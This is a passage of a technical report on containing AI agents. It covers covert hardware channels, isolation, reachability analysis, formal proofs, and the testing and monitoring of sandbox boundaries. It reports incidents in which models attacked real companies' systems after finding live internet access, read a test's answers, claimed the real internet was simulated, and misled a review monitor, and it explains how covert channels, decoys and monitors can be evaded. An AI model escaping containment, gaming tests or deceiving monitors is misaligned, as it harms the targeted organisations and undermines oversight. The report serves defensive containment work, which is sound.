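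Short messages can also be valuable because of the computation that produced them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers how to monitor everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers. It concludes that trying to stop every bit from escaping is probably futile, and warns that someone could still run a hidden computation inside and send out only a brief result. The paper recommends checking how the computers' processing power is used as well as watching their connections.

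Several slow channels can also combine to carry as much data as a fast one, just as a broker's separate bit budgets add up to a larger one. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) measures containment by the total number of bits that can cross a boundary in a given period, and warns that an agent that can start other agents can multiply that total.

Current US guidance sets no comparable speed limit. In a security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, NIST tells organisations to look for possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, but it leaves this control out of its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. myctrl.tools' *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* describes the analysis as worthwhile where information might cross between security domains, for example in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An isolated agent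 next to an internet-connected workload fits that description well.

### Separating and disguising activity

The most dependable defence is to run separate groups on different computers. The groups then share no processor cache, memory controller or GPU, so this also protects against undiscovered flaws in those parts. The operator still has to check shared network equipment and storage. The main drawback is idle hardware, since three groups that each need 30% of a computer would occupy three computers instead of one. MICA, which joins confidential virtual machines through fixed channels, already requires each group to fit on one computer, so an operator could give each group its own.

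A cheaper option is to keep the groups on one computer but give each group its own copy of the part they would compete for. Song and colleagues tested a server with two memory controllers, where memory reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. Activity behind the same controller added 336 nanoseconds, while activity behind the other controller added 0.3. The study didn't measure the drawbacks of this arrangement, which restricts where jobs can run and may slow some access to memory. It also protects only against competition for the controller, so GPUs joined by NVLink would still share that link.

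*Partitioning* reserves some parts of a device for each user. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each user separate computing units. According to Han and Talbot, MIG stops a related attack in which one program slows another, but it makes sharing less flexible. MIG should also stop their covert channel, which requires both programs to use the same computing units.

But MIG partitions still share the counters in PAGE404, which Nazaraliyev and colleagues used to send data between partitions. They propose dividing the counters as well and isolating the work that the shared driver does for each partition. Nvidia told them that it didn't consider the finding a security issue, because the leaked information was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. Nvidia's point about coarse information is somewhat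 persuasive for side channels, but much weaker for partial isolation, where the programs may cooperate and 8.5 kilobits per second is enough to send a document in half a minute.

Hardware designers can also make delays independent of what programs do. Oh and Sasaki suggest slowing the fast accesses in the compressed cache to match the slow ones. In their simulation, fast accesses took 122 processor cycles and slow ones took 139, so the change would make each fast access about 14% slower. Bostancı and colleagues tested memory that carries out its protective refreshes at a fixed rate. This slowed programs by 7.0% on average with memory like that expected in the near future, and by more with chips more vulnerable to RowHammer. Randomising when refreshes happen slowed programs less and reduced the channel's capacity by 86%. The same reduction would still leave the channel of 38.6 kilobits per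 second with about 5.4 kilobits per second.

Programs can also disguise their own activity. Song and colleagues had a program use a constant 256 mebibytes of memory regardless of what it was doing, and an attacker who adapted to this defence did no better than chance. This protects a program's privacy but doesn't stop covert signalling, because the sender can leave the disguise off.

Making clocks less precise has limits as a defence. Zhang and colleagues note that honest programs need accurate clocks and that an attacker can find or build another one. Hiding other measurements has similar limits. When the researchers restricted readings of NVLink's activity counters to one per second, an observer could still identify 3D characters with an F1 score above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing. When they blocked the counters completely, estimates based on timing gave a score above 83%.

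### Time protection in seL4

An operating system can also control how programs take turns. *Time Protection* (2018) describes this approach for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers have also proved how information can flow through it. *Time protection* puts programs into separate security domains and tries to stop one domain's activity from affecting the timing of another. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains the main steps:

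1. The system divides shared caches through *cache colouring*, which gives each domain memory that uses a different part of the cache. Each domain also has its own copy of the kernel, because even shared code that nobody can change can carry a signal.
2. Before the processor switches to another domain, the kernel clears the caches and other temporary records that the domains use in turn.
3. The next domain starts only after a fixed delay. Clearing the caches takes longer if the previous domain changed more data, so without this delay the length of the switch would reveal something about that domain.

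The delay has to cover the slowest possible switch, so the processor often waits longer than necessary. When messages between programs were tested without this delay, the other mechanisms added negligible overhead on x86 processors, but the separate kernel copies added significant overhead on Arm.

Software can clear only what the processor allows it to clear. *fence.t.s* (2024) added an instruction for this purpose to the OpenC910 processor design. The instruction closed all the timing channels within a processor core and reduced performance by 1.0%. That figure covers programs that take turns on a core, but not competition between cores for memory.

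Proofs of time protection are still incomplete. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) moved the mechanisms to RISC-V, an open family of processor designs, and simplified them to make verification easier. Tests showed no loss of effectiveness. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison described new ways to send messages from one domain to another without a timing signal in either direction. These mechanisms had not yet been verified to enforce time protection.

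Time protection only partly solves the problem for agent teams. Domains that run simultaneously on different cores can still compete for the memory controller, and the seL4 mechanisms do not work inside a GPU. Most agent software is also built for Linux, so moving it to seL4 would take considerable work.

### Is this a practical risk?

Defenders can reasonably give these channels low priority, because a sender needs a cooperating receiver on the right hardware and usually some way to distinguish its signal from other activity. Agents also often have simpler ways to communicate. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an ordinary package service, so they did not need to measure delays of a few hundred nanoseconds.

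Real workloads can also produce much weaker signals than laboratory programs. Song and colleagues tried to detect the activity of vLLM with LMCache, a standard system for serving language models, in four increasingly demanding settings, and did no better than chance in any of them. This is reassuring about side channels, but a covert sender can deliberately create stronger activity than a normal workload would.

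The opposing view is that signalling through shared hardware matters more as operators close easier routes. A persistent agent that cannot use the package service or name lookups has more reason to examine the hardware it shares. Copies of the same model may also be more willing to cooperate than programs from unrelated customers. OpenAI's agents learned from traces in a shared cache that other agents were present, though no published account of that incident describes them signalling through hardware timing.

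In their design for an agent operating system, Zhao and colleagues accept that agents will always have some hidden channels and aim to make them slow enough to model and monitor. This is sensible for ordinary work, but it may not be enough when an agent can read a valuable key, because even a very slow channel can transmit the key.

Most operators should secure package services, name lookups and tool servers before they redesign their hardware. Two hardware precautions are easy enough to take at the same time. Agents that don't need a GPU should have no access to one, so that they can't directly use the GPU channels described here. Operators should also keep isolated agents off computers that run untrusted programs with internet access. For agents that handle model weights or important credentials, separate computers are worth the extra cost, because partitions and software defences have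 repeatedly left some shared component exposed.

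## Proving from the design that no outward path exists

An operator can look for outward paths before any agent starts. *Reachability analysis* uses a list of components and permitted connections to work out everywhere an agent's information could go. It covers every route those connections allow, whereas trying to break out of a running system tests only the routes somebody thought of. However, it misses any route that depends on a connection the list leaves out.

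### Following the arrows

For the planner, coder and tester, the list of where information can go is short:

- Planner → broker, gateway
- Coder → broker, mirror, gateway
- Tester → broker, mirror, gateway
- Broker → planner, coder, tester
- Gateway → planner, coder, tester, model
- Model → gateway
- Mirror → coder, tester, and also the internet if it fetches packages on demand

The search starts with a set that contains only the planner. Each round adds every component that an arrow from the set leads to, and the search ends when a round adds nothing:

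$$R_0=\{\text{planner}\} \qquad\qquad R_{k+1}=R_k\cup\{v : u\to v \text{ for some } u\in R_k\}$$

| Round | Added with a live mirror | Added with a fixed snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker, gateway | Broker, gateway |
| 2 | Coder, tester, model | Coder, tester, model |
| 3 | Mirror | Mirror |
| 4 | Internet | Nothing |

The planner can reach the internet in four steps with the live mirror, but with the snapshot the search finds only seven components, all inside the boundary. The coder and tester are among the seven, so the search has also found everything they can reach, and there is no need to run it separately for each agent. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it takes little time even on a network with millions of arrows.

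Even if the operator stops the broker from delivering messages to the coder and tester, the search still finds planner → gateway → coder → mirror → internet, because the gateway serves all the agents and might mix up their data. The operator should delete the arrows between agents at the gateway only with good evidence that it keeps their prompts and answers apart. The snapshot's good result also depends on the assumption that the model runs inside the boundary and cannot search the web.

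### Tools for real networks

In a real network, whether one machine can reach another depends on the packet, and devices along the way may rewrite the packet's address. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) follows all possible packets at once. It treats a packet's header, which holds its addresses and other delivery details, as a row of zeros and ones. An x stands for either digit, so one pattern can describe many headers. Each device is modeled as a function that takes any incoming header and gives the headers that come out and where each one leaves.

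Their small example uses eight-digit headers and asks what host *a* can send to host *b*:

1. The search starts with xxxxxxxx, which covers all 256 headers.
2. A router forwards only 1001xxxx and 0011xxxx.
3. A firewall passes only headers ending in 10, which leaves 1001xx10 and 0011xx10.
4. Another router sends 10010x10 towards *b* and 10011x10 to an address translator. The rest never reach *b*.
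5. The translator changes the first three digits, so 10011x10 arrives as 01011x10.

Only four of the 256 headers get through. If none had, no packet could travel from *a* to *b*. The tool can also work backwards from *b* to find which headers *a* would have to send to reach it, so an administrator knows what to block.

Kazemian and colleagues analysed Stanford University's main network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules, with software running on a laptop. Building the model took 151 seconds. Checking what could pass from the student dormitories' router to the computer science department's took 13 seconds and confirmed that the restrictions administrators had intended were in place. The software also found packets that could circulate endlessly between two virtual networks, although each network had its own protection against loops.

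The same method can check that unrelated groups of agents stay isolated from each other. Traffic can leak between groups that use different headers if a device rewrites one group's headers into the other's. With 500 groups of 50 patterns each, checking a new rewriting rule for such leaks took about a quarter of a second.

For Kubernetes, Red Hat's *Build-time network policy tools* read the files that describe an application and its network rules, and list the connections they allow. They don't need a running cluster. A sample result has three lines:

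| From | To | Allowed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Any address | Frontend | TCP, port 8080 |
| Frontend | Any address | UDP, port 53 |
| Frontend | Backend | TCP, port 9090 |

A backend that cannot open any connection can still send data out through its replies. If a frontend connects to it and can send data to any address, data can travel from the backend to the frontend and then to the internet. To check for isolation, an operator has to draw each allowed connection as an arrow, add a second arrow in the opposite direction for replies, and see whether any path leads from the backend to the internet. The diagram also has to include name lookups, which normally use port 53, because they leaked data from Amazon's code interpreter.

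Red Hat's tools can also show which rules allow a connection and compare two versions of an application. One example starts with a rule that lets only the frontend connect to the backend, and only on port 9090. Adding a single hyphen splits those two conditions into separate rules, so any address can now connect to the backend on that port. The edit looks trivial in an ordinary text comparison, but Red Hat's comparison lists the new connection. A sample from NP-Guard's *netpol-analyzer*, an open-source program for the same job, shows a repair that removes a shopping-cart data store's unrestricted access to outside addresses.

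### What the list leaves out

Network rules don't describe what a service does with the requests it receives. OpenAI's containers had no direct internet connection, so an analysis of their packets alone could have concluded that no outward path existed, even though a flaw in the package service created one. The safe approach is to treat each service in the design diagram as if an agent controlled it, and draw an arrow from every input to every output that its network connections allow. A live mirror fails this check because it connects to the outside, while a snapshot server passes if it has no outside connection.

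Permitted services can also relay data even when they have no flaw to exploit. A header-based tool treats a public code-hosting site as one destination, so the operator has to add arrows by hand from the site to everyone who can read it.

Relays also occur inside programs. *Reachability, Not Observation* tested a trading application whose AI component must never place orders. An existing test, which searched one source file for forbidden function names, caught two of eight planted holes. A new tool that followed the function calls each entry point could trigger caught all eight.

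On another program, however, the new tool first reported that three entry points could reach dangerous functions, when the true number was 11. It hadn't followed one type of internal message or recognised one way of naming software modules. The tool gives no result if it finds a destination that the map doesn't list, a safeguard that would also suit networks.

Administrators or agents may also change the rules after a check. Kazemian and colleagues acknowledge that periodic checks can miss problems that appear and disappear between them. *Real Time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* proposes checking every change from a central controller. This works only if nobody can bypass the controller, so operators also need live probes. Attestation can show which rules a machine loaded at the start.

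### Connections that change over time

Checking the network at every moment can still miss an outward path. For example, the mirror might serve agents by day, then disconnect from them and fetch missing packages from the internet at night.

| Period | Open connection | Path from coder to internet at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Coder – mirror | None |
| Night | Mirror – internet | None |

During the day, the coder requests a package and the mirror stores the request. At night the mirror acts on the request, and information from the coder reaches the internet. This path depends on the order of the connections and on the mirror keeping data between them. If the mirror downloads everything before the agents start and never connects again, the same two connections are harmless. If it needs regular updates, the operator can replace the server and its storage before each one, so that no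 data from the coder remains when the mirror connects to the internet.

A simple precaution is to put every connection that will ever exist on one map and search it for an outward path. If there is none, no order of connections can create one. This search may raise false alarms, such as for the mirror that downloads only beforehand. A more exact search records when information arrives at each component and follows only the connections that are open then or later.

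*Reachability, Not Observation* measures how much a check of the network at a single moment can miss. Its smallest example has four computers, numbered 0 to 3. At even steps, 0 is connected to 1 and 2 to 3. At odd steps, 0 is connected to 2 and 1 to 3. There is no path from 0 to 3 at any single step, but information can go from 0 to 1 at an even step and then from 1 to 3 at the next step.

Suppose a defender wants to separate computers 0 and 1 from computers 2 and 3. No links connect the two pairs at even steps, but two links do at odd steps. The defender has to either block both links permanently or know the schedule and block them only at odd steps, which averages one blocked link per step.

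The paper also considers larger networks in which $A$ crossing links are always open and another $R$ open together, once every $T$ steps:

| Defender's method | Number of links |
|---|---|
| Look once, at a typical moment | $A$ visible |
| Block every crossing link permanently | $A+R$ blocked |
| Follow the schedule exactly | $A+R/T$ blocked on average |

In a simulation of 16,384 computers, $A$ was 2, $R$ was 8,192 and $T$ was 14. A single observation typically showed 2 links, although 8,194 needed blocking. Following the schedule required only 587 blocks on average, but the intruder got through every time if the clock was one step late. A defender who watched for half the cycle and blocked the links that appeared had about an even chance of success.

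Most networks change less than this. In two years of internet routing data ending in September 2026, the total number of different links leaving a region was about 1.5 to 1.6 times the number in a typical snapshot. Very large gaps arise in networks designed to rotate their links, such as some optical networks in data centres. Agent systems are more likely to have the day-and-night problem, through scheduled updates and temporary maintenance connections.

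Agents can also pass information to their own later sessions. In the paper's inventory of one coding agent, six of ten kinds of action, including saving code to a repository, sending messages and scheduling future work, left something that would survive a reset. Removing the agent's network tools closed none of these routes. The counts are rough because the agent classified the tools from their descriptions, in a single session.

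The network results also rest on the simplifying assumptions that all computers operate in step, the intruder only follows links, and every link counts equally regardless of its capacity. The paper uses one fixed way of dividing the network, which may not be the easiest to defend. The basic argument about order and memory does not depend on these assumptions.

### Noninterference

To show that no information flows from one part of a system to another, a designer needs a precise definition of what that means. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it as *noninterference*, which means that nothing the secret side does affects what the other side observes.

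Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a system that starts in state $s_0$. Let $\alpha$ be any sequence of actions, and let $\text{run}(s_0,\alpha)$ be the state that results. The function $\text{purge}(\alpha,v)$ deletes every action by a party that must not influence observer $v$. The system is secure if, for every sequence $\alpha$ and every action $a$ that $v$ could take next,

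$$\text{output}(\text{run}(s_0,\alpha),a)=\text{output}(\text{run}(s_0,\text{purge}(\alpha,v)),a)$$

For example, suppose two agents on unrelated tasks share a package cache that fetches on demand. Agent A requests a package, and agent B then checks whether the cache holds it. B gets the answer "yes", but would have gotten "no" without A's request, so A interferes with B. With a fixed snapshot, B gets the same answer whether or not A requests the package.

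Nobody can test every possible sequence, so proofs use an *unwinding theorem*, which reduces the problem to single actions. The designer first defines when two states look the same to an observer, and then proves three conditions:

1. If two states look the same to the observer, its next action has the same result in both.
2. If two states look the same, they still do after the same action in each.
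3. An action by a forbidden party doesn't change how the state looks to the observer.

If all three hold for every single action, the equation holds for sequences of any length.

### Permitting named flows

This definition is too strict for partial isolation, where the planner should be able to influence the coder, but only through the broker. A working broker violates any policy that forbids the planner from influencing the coder, because deleting the planner's actions also removes the messages the coder would receive. But a policy that permits this influence also permits a hidden channel that bypasses the broker.

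Rushby describes the same problem in an encryption device, where information must pass from one side to the other only through two approved components. The solution is *intransitive noninterference*, which builds on work by Haigh and Young. It deletes the planner's action only if no later action by the broker could have passed the information on.

| What happens before the coder looks | Planner's action deleted? |
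|---|---|
| Planner acts, then broker acts | No, so it may affect the coder |
| Planner acts | Yes, so it must make no difference |
| Broker acts, then planner acts | Yes, so it must make no difference |

Order matters here for the same reason as with the nightly mirror. No chain of permitted flows leads from an agent to an outside observer, so for that observer the definition deletes all the agents' actions and is as strict as the original.

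A broker that forwards everything unchecked also satisfies this definition. Rushby treats the required behavior of approved components as a separate problem, so the broker's limits on format and rate need their own proof. The definitions have been hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to permit named flows was incorrect, and Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also incorrect. He checked his own version by computer.

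### What seL4's proof covers

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the small operating-system kernel of the same name enforces a form of intransitive noninterference. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. It assumes that every program running on the kernel is malicious, knows the system's code and cooperates with the others. This assumption suits persistent agents that may work together.

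The kernel divides programs into partitions, which take turns running on a fixed schedule. The existence and schedule of other partitions may be visible to a partition, but information about their contents can reach it only through permitted flows. A one-way message also reveals nothing about the receiver to the sender, because the kernel responds the same way whatever the receiver's state. Partitions can run whole copies of a modified Linux, so not all existing software has to be rewritten.

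Trying to prove isolation in the seL4 kernel exposed leaks that surprised even experienced seL4 developers. The kernel removes an object when a program deletes the last reference to it, so a program could delete its own reference to discover whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues prevented this by requiring an extra reference that no program can delete. As a result, the channels between partitions must stay fixed, so an operator has to plan in advance for any agents to be added later.

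The information-flow work took about 51 person-months: 26 for the security proofs, 23 for removing ambiguity from the kernel's specification, and two for adding the partition schedule. This work built on an earlier proof that the C code matches its specification, which took about 25 person-years, and on access-control work that took another 10 person-months. The total is about 30 person-years for a program smaller than many web applications.

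The proof assumes that the compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, start-up code and hardware work correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes much of the need to trust the compiler. The information-flow proof covers only one processor core and requires the operator to turn off direct memory access, which GPUs and fast network cards normally use.

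Timing is the most important exclusion. Partitions can still signal through shared caches, or by making a system call just before their turn ends, which delays the next partition. Time protection is meant to close such channels. A proof about the kernel also doesn't cover the software running on it, such as a package mirror.

### The falling cost of proofs

As of late 2026, the effort spent on seL4 is a poor guide to how much work a similar proof would take. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, write that AI is removing the historic burden of writing specifications and proofs by hand. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program can check every step.

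It may even become practical to require proofs for individual actions. In the system that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, an agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects a formal contract. In one example, a planted email tells a travel agent's AI to send a family's passport to an unapproved address. The AI cannot prove that the recipient is approved, so the call does not run. This works only if the agent has no other way to act on the outside world, so the system still depends on a secure boundary.

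People also still have to decide what to prove, even when proofs take less work. A contract can permit something its writers never intended, and a correct proof that the system meets the contract won't fix that. For seL4, people had to decide which kernel features to disable and whether real hardware matched the model.

For an agent system, it makes sense to verify the smallest critical components first, such as a broker that checks messages against a fixed format or a server that only hands out stored packages.

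## Testing and watching a running boundary

A running system may have an outward path that its design does not, because somebody built it differently or changed it later. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six test runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations from an environment that should have had no internet access.

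### An open route that nobody checked

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but their machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models did not have to break out of anything to reach the real systems, and they entered them by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords.

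Testing every route to the internet before the runs, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. The mistake also caused no visible trouble. People complain when a filter blocks a route they need, but an extra open route can go unnoticed for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions either.

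Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, so the six harmful runs were about one in 23,500. A reviewer reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Attempting one connection from inside the misconfigured environment before any model started would have revealed the open route.

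In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that this review had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. The review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. It found no other case as serious as the four.

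The same testing environment also exposed other developers' models. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. OpenAI has described a similar incident at Irregular involving one of its models.

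Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached outside its test environment by a route that the rules allowed. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, ran the model in an environment built with UK AISI's Inspect software. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports Frontier's explanation that an allowlist meant for package maintenance had left GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the test's own files from there and read the answers. UK AISI replied that Inspect's users are responsible for such settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. A test for general internet access might have missed this gap, because the rules blocked most of the web. The operator also needed to test the permitted sites and check what they contained.

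### Six sandboxes with a false label

Operators can also be wrong about sandboxes they set up themselves. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks of October 2026 for training coding agents. Some had a label saying they could not send traffic out. In a live check, all six sandboxes with that label reached the internet.

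Network rules did the blocking, not the label, and only a modified version of the program that creates sandboxes installed them. The six sandboxes in the check came from a version without that change, so they lacked the rules. The program now attaches the label only after installing the rules, and later tests of TCP connections and name lookups passed.

The other 2,540 sandboxes with the label did have the rules, so a random test of 100 of the 2,546 would have had only about a 21% chance of including one of the six that didn't. Testing every sandbox when it starts is safer. Yan and colleagues now run a small program inside each sandbox used for grading, which compares the sandbox's outbound access and seven other settings with the declared values. To test the program, they declared wrong values for two settings on 240 sandboxes, and it rejected all 240. In ordinary use, 116 of 7,514 readings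 showed a memory limit that differed from the declared one.

Another live check found that a sandbox from an unrelated job could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, because the program that accepted commands did not require a credential. A sandbox with internet access could have collected data from a blocked sandbox and sent it out. Amazon's team added a credential requirement and an inbound rule limiting what could connect. With both the inbound and outbound rules in place, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

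### A test plan for the three agents

Suppose the planner, coder and tester use a model inside the boundary and a package server with a fixed snapshot. To test this system, the operator needs a server outside the boundary and a domain name, and should own both. The operator can then read their logs, and test traffic that gets past a failed filter won't reach a stranger's computer. Fictional targets should also use names that the operator owns. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a fictional company shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked.

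| Test | Number | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that the work needs | 9 | Works |
| Direct connection from one agent to another | 6 | Fails |
| Planner to package server | 1 | Fails |
| Each of the seven components to the outside server, by TCP, UDP, ICMP and name lookup | 28 | Fails, with nothing in the outside log |
| Harmless marker that one run tries to leave in each shared service for an unrelated run | 3 | The other run cannot find it |

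These 47 tests take little time to run automatically. The seven components are the three agents, the broker, the package server, the gateway and the model. The services need the same outward tests as the agents, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's connections. If the network uses both IPv4 and IPv6, the operator should repeat the outward tests for each, since a rule written for one may not cover the other. Tools that run outside the sandbox, such as a page-fetcher, need their own tests.

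The outward tests should run in this order:

1. The operator runs each test from an ordinary computer with internet access. It should succeed and appear in the outside server's log. Without this step, a test might seem to pass only because the outside server is down.
2. The operator runs the same test from inside the boundary, where it should fail.
3. The operator checks the outside log again. A message can get out even if no reply comes back, so an error inside the sandbox does not prove that the filter stopped it.

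The full set of tests should run again after any change to the rules, the services, the sandbox image or the program that creates sandboxes. A shorter set should run whenever a sandbox starts, before the agent gets control, and a sandbox that fails should not open. Scheduled tests can catch changes nobody reported, and OpenAI is adding automated probers for this purpose after its incident. Live tests supplement reachability analysis but do not replace it.

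### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic published rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation.

They should also have the model under test review the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to get out. People supervise the model closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This tests the boundary against an agent about as capable as those it has to hold, which a fixed list of connection tests cannot do. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may include thousands of runs and a short trial gives the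 model fewer chances to find a rare fault. A similar exercise at UK AISI found misconfigurations in the institute's own cloud systems.

Evaluators must also confirm that each task is possible to solve. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it could not reach its target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It recognised that it could not finish and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried seven more times before the session ended. Evaluators should therefore test the command for giving up as well as the task.

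Yan and colleagues run a simple check on each coding task before training starts. A known correct solution has to pass in the real configuration, and an empty one has to fail. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. It is worth repeating when the boundary changes, because 11 of 500 known solutions got a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic.

Anthropic's rules also require prompts to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, a model that finds a connection may conclude that it is simulated. Some models in the incidents reasoned this way, although Anthropic later concluded that they had been biased towards ignoring strong evidence that the internet was real.

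Replays of the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 support the rule. When restarted from the original transcript, the model engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed a long-established business hardly changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter and stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Most of the stuck agents in Wang and colleagues' message-board experiment also ignored an explicit rule. Clear instructions take little effort to write and probably prevent many incidents, but the boundary still has to work when agents ignore them.

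### What clean results prove

Suppose an operator runs $n$ trials and no agent gets out. If every trial has the same chance $p$ of failure and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \qquad\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one escape. An operator who plans 10,000 runs and will accept a 1% chance of any escape needs a failure rate of about one in a million, which would take about three million clean trials to establish.

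The upper bound on an error rate depends on what counts as a trial. Yan and colleagues tested a method for cleaning and reusing sandboxes and found no wrong results in 787 gradings. These gradings covered only 86 different tasks, and several gradings of the same task are not independent, so the team based the bound on 86 trials, which gave 3.4% per task. Using 787 would have given a misleadingly low 0.4%.

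Configuration faults often repeat in every sandbox created the same way. All six sandboxes in Amazon's check failed because one version of a program left out the rules, so testing any one of them would have found the fault. A thousand passing tests on sandboxes from the corrected version would not have found it. The operator should test each way of creating a sandbox instead of repeating the easiest test.

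Agents break the assumptions in other ways:

- *Sharing.* If agents can read each other's findings, one success may give all of them a way out. Suppose 1,000 runs consist of 20 groups of 50, with contact inside each group but none between groups. The operator has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 14% per group.
- *Difficult tasks.* Escape attempts may cluster where agents are stuck, as the discussions on OpenAI's message board did. If 1,000 clean runs include 220 on tasks that no model has solved, the bound for those tasks is about 1.4%.
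- *Learning and new models.* An agent can use what it learned from a failed attempt in the next one, so the chance of failure does not stay constant. It can also change sharply between models. In simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in none.

The bound is useful for faults that occur by chance, such as a network rule that occasionally loads too late. It does not reliably show how likely a persistent agent is to escape. Supervised probing by the strongest available model is better evidence of that, though it does not give a percentage.

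### Logs, decoys and monitors

Tests can miss a route out, so the operator also needs to watch the system while agents work. Network logs are the simplest source of evidence. If an environment should have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is reason to raise an alarm, regardless of what the agent intended. The log should also include refused connections, since a series of them may show that an agent is searching for a way out. Agents must not be able to change the log.

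Ordinary security products may not detect an agent's behaviour. During UK AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Supervised probing is therefore a good time to test the alarms as well as the sandbox.

A *tripwire* is a decoy that no legitimate task needs, such as a fake password or an unused server. Anything that touches it triggers an alarm. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. Tripwires can produce few false alarms if ordinary work never goes near them, but false alarms are harder to avoid in a hacking test, where agents look for passwords as part of the task. In such a test, the decoy should be clearly outside the area the agent may explore. It must also give no real access. An agent that recognises a decoy can avoid it, so a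 lack of alarms does not show that agents have stayed within their limits.

Other monitors use a language model to read an agent's reasoning and actions, either live, when they can block an action, or afterwards from the transcript. Anthropic tested several on the first three incidents, and the next table shows the results for two of these monitors. One is the live monitor in Anthropic's coding product, which it had not built for such cases. The other is part of its system for later review, which is meant mainly to catch sabotage but also unusually reckless actions.

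| Model in the incident | Actions that the live monitor would have blocked | Result from later review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught; it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had done |

The review monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the internal research model, however, it was the reasoning that revealed the attack. An operator should therefore run one monitor that reads everything and another that sees only actions and results, and treat an alarm from either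 as serious.

Anthropic has since built a live monitor that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. But it built the monitor after studying those incidents, so the test does not show how well the monitor would recognise an unfamiliar method.

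### Authority to stop a run

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but let the evaluation that triggered it continue.

OpenAI has since changed the default. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI then expects teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are paged may also end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

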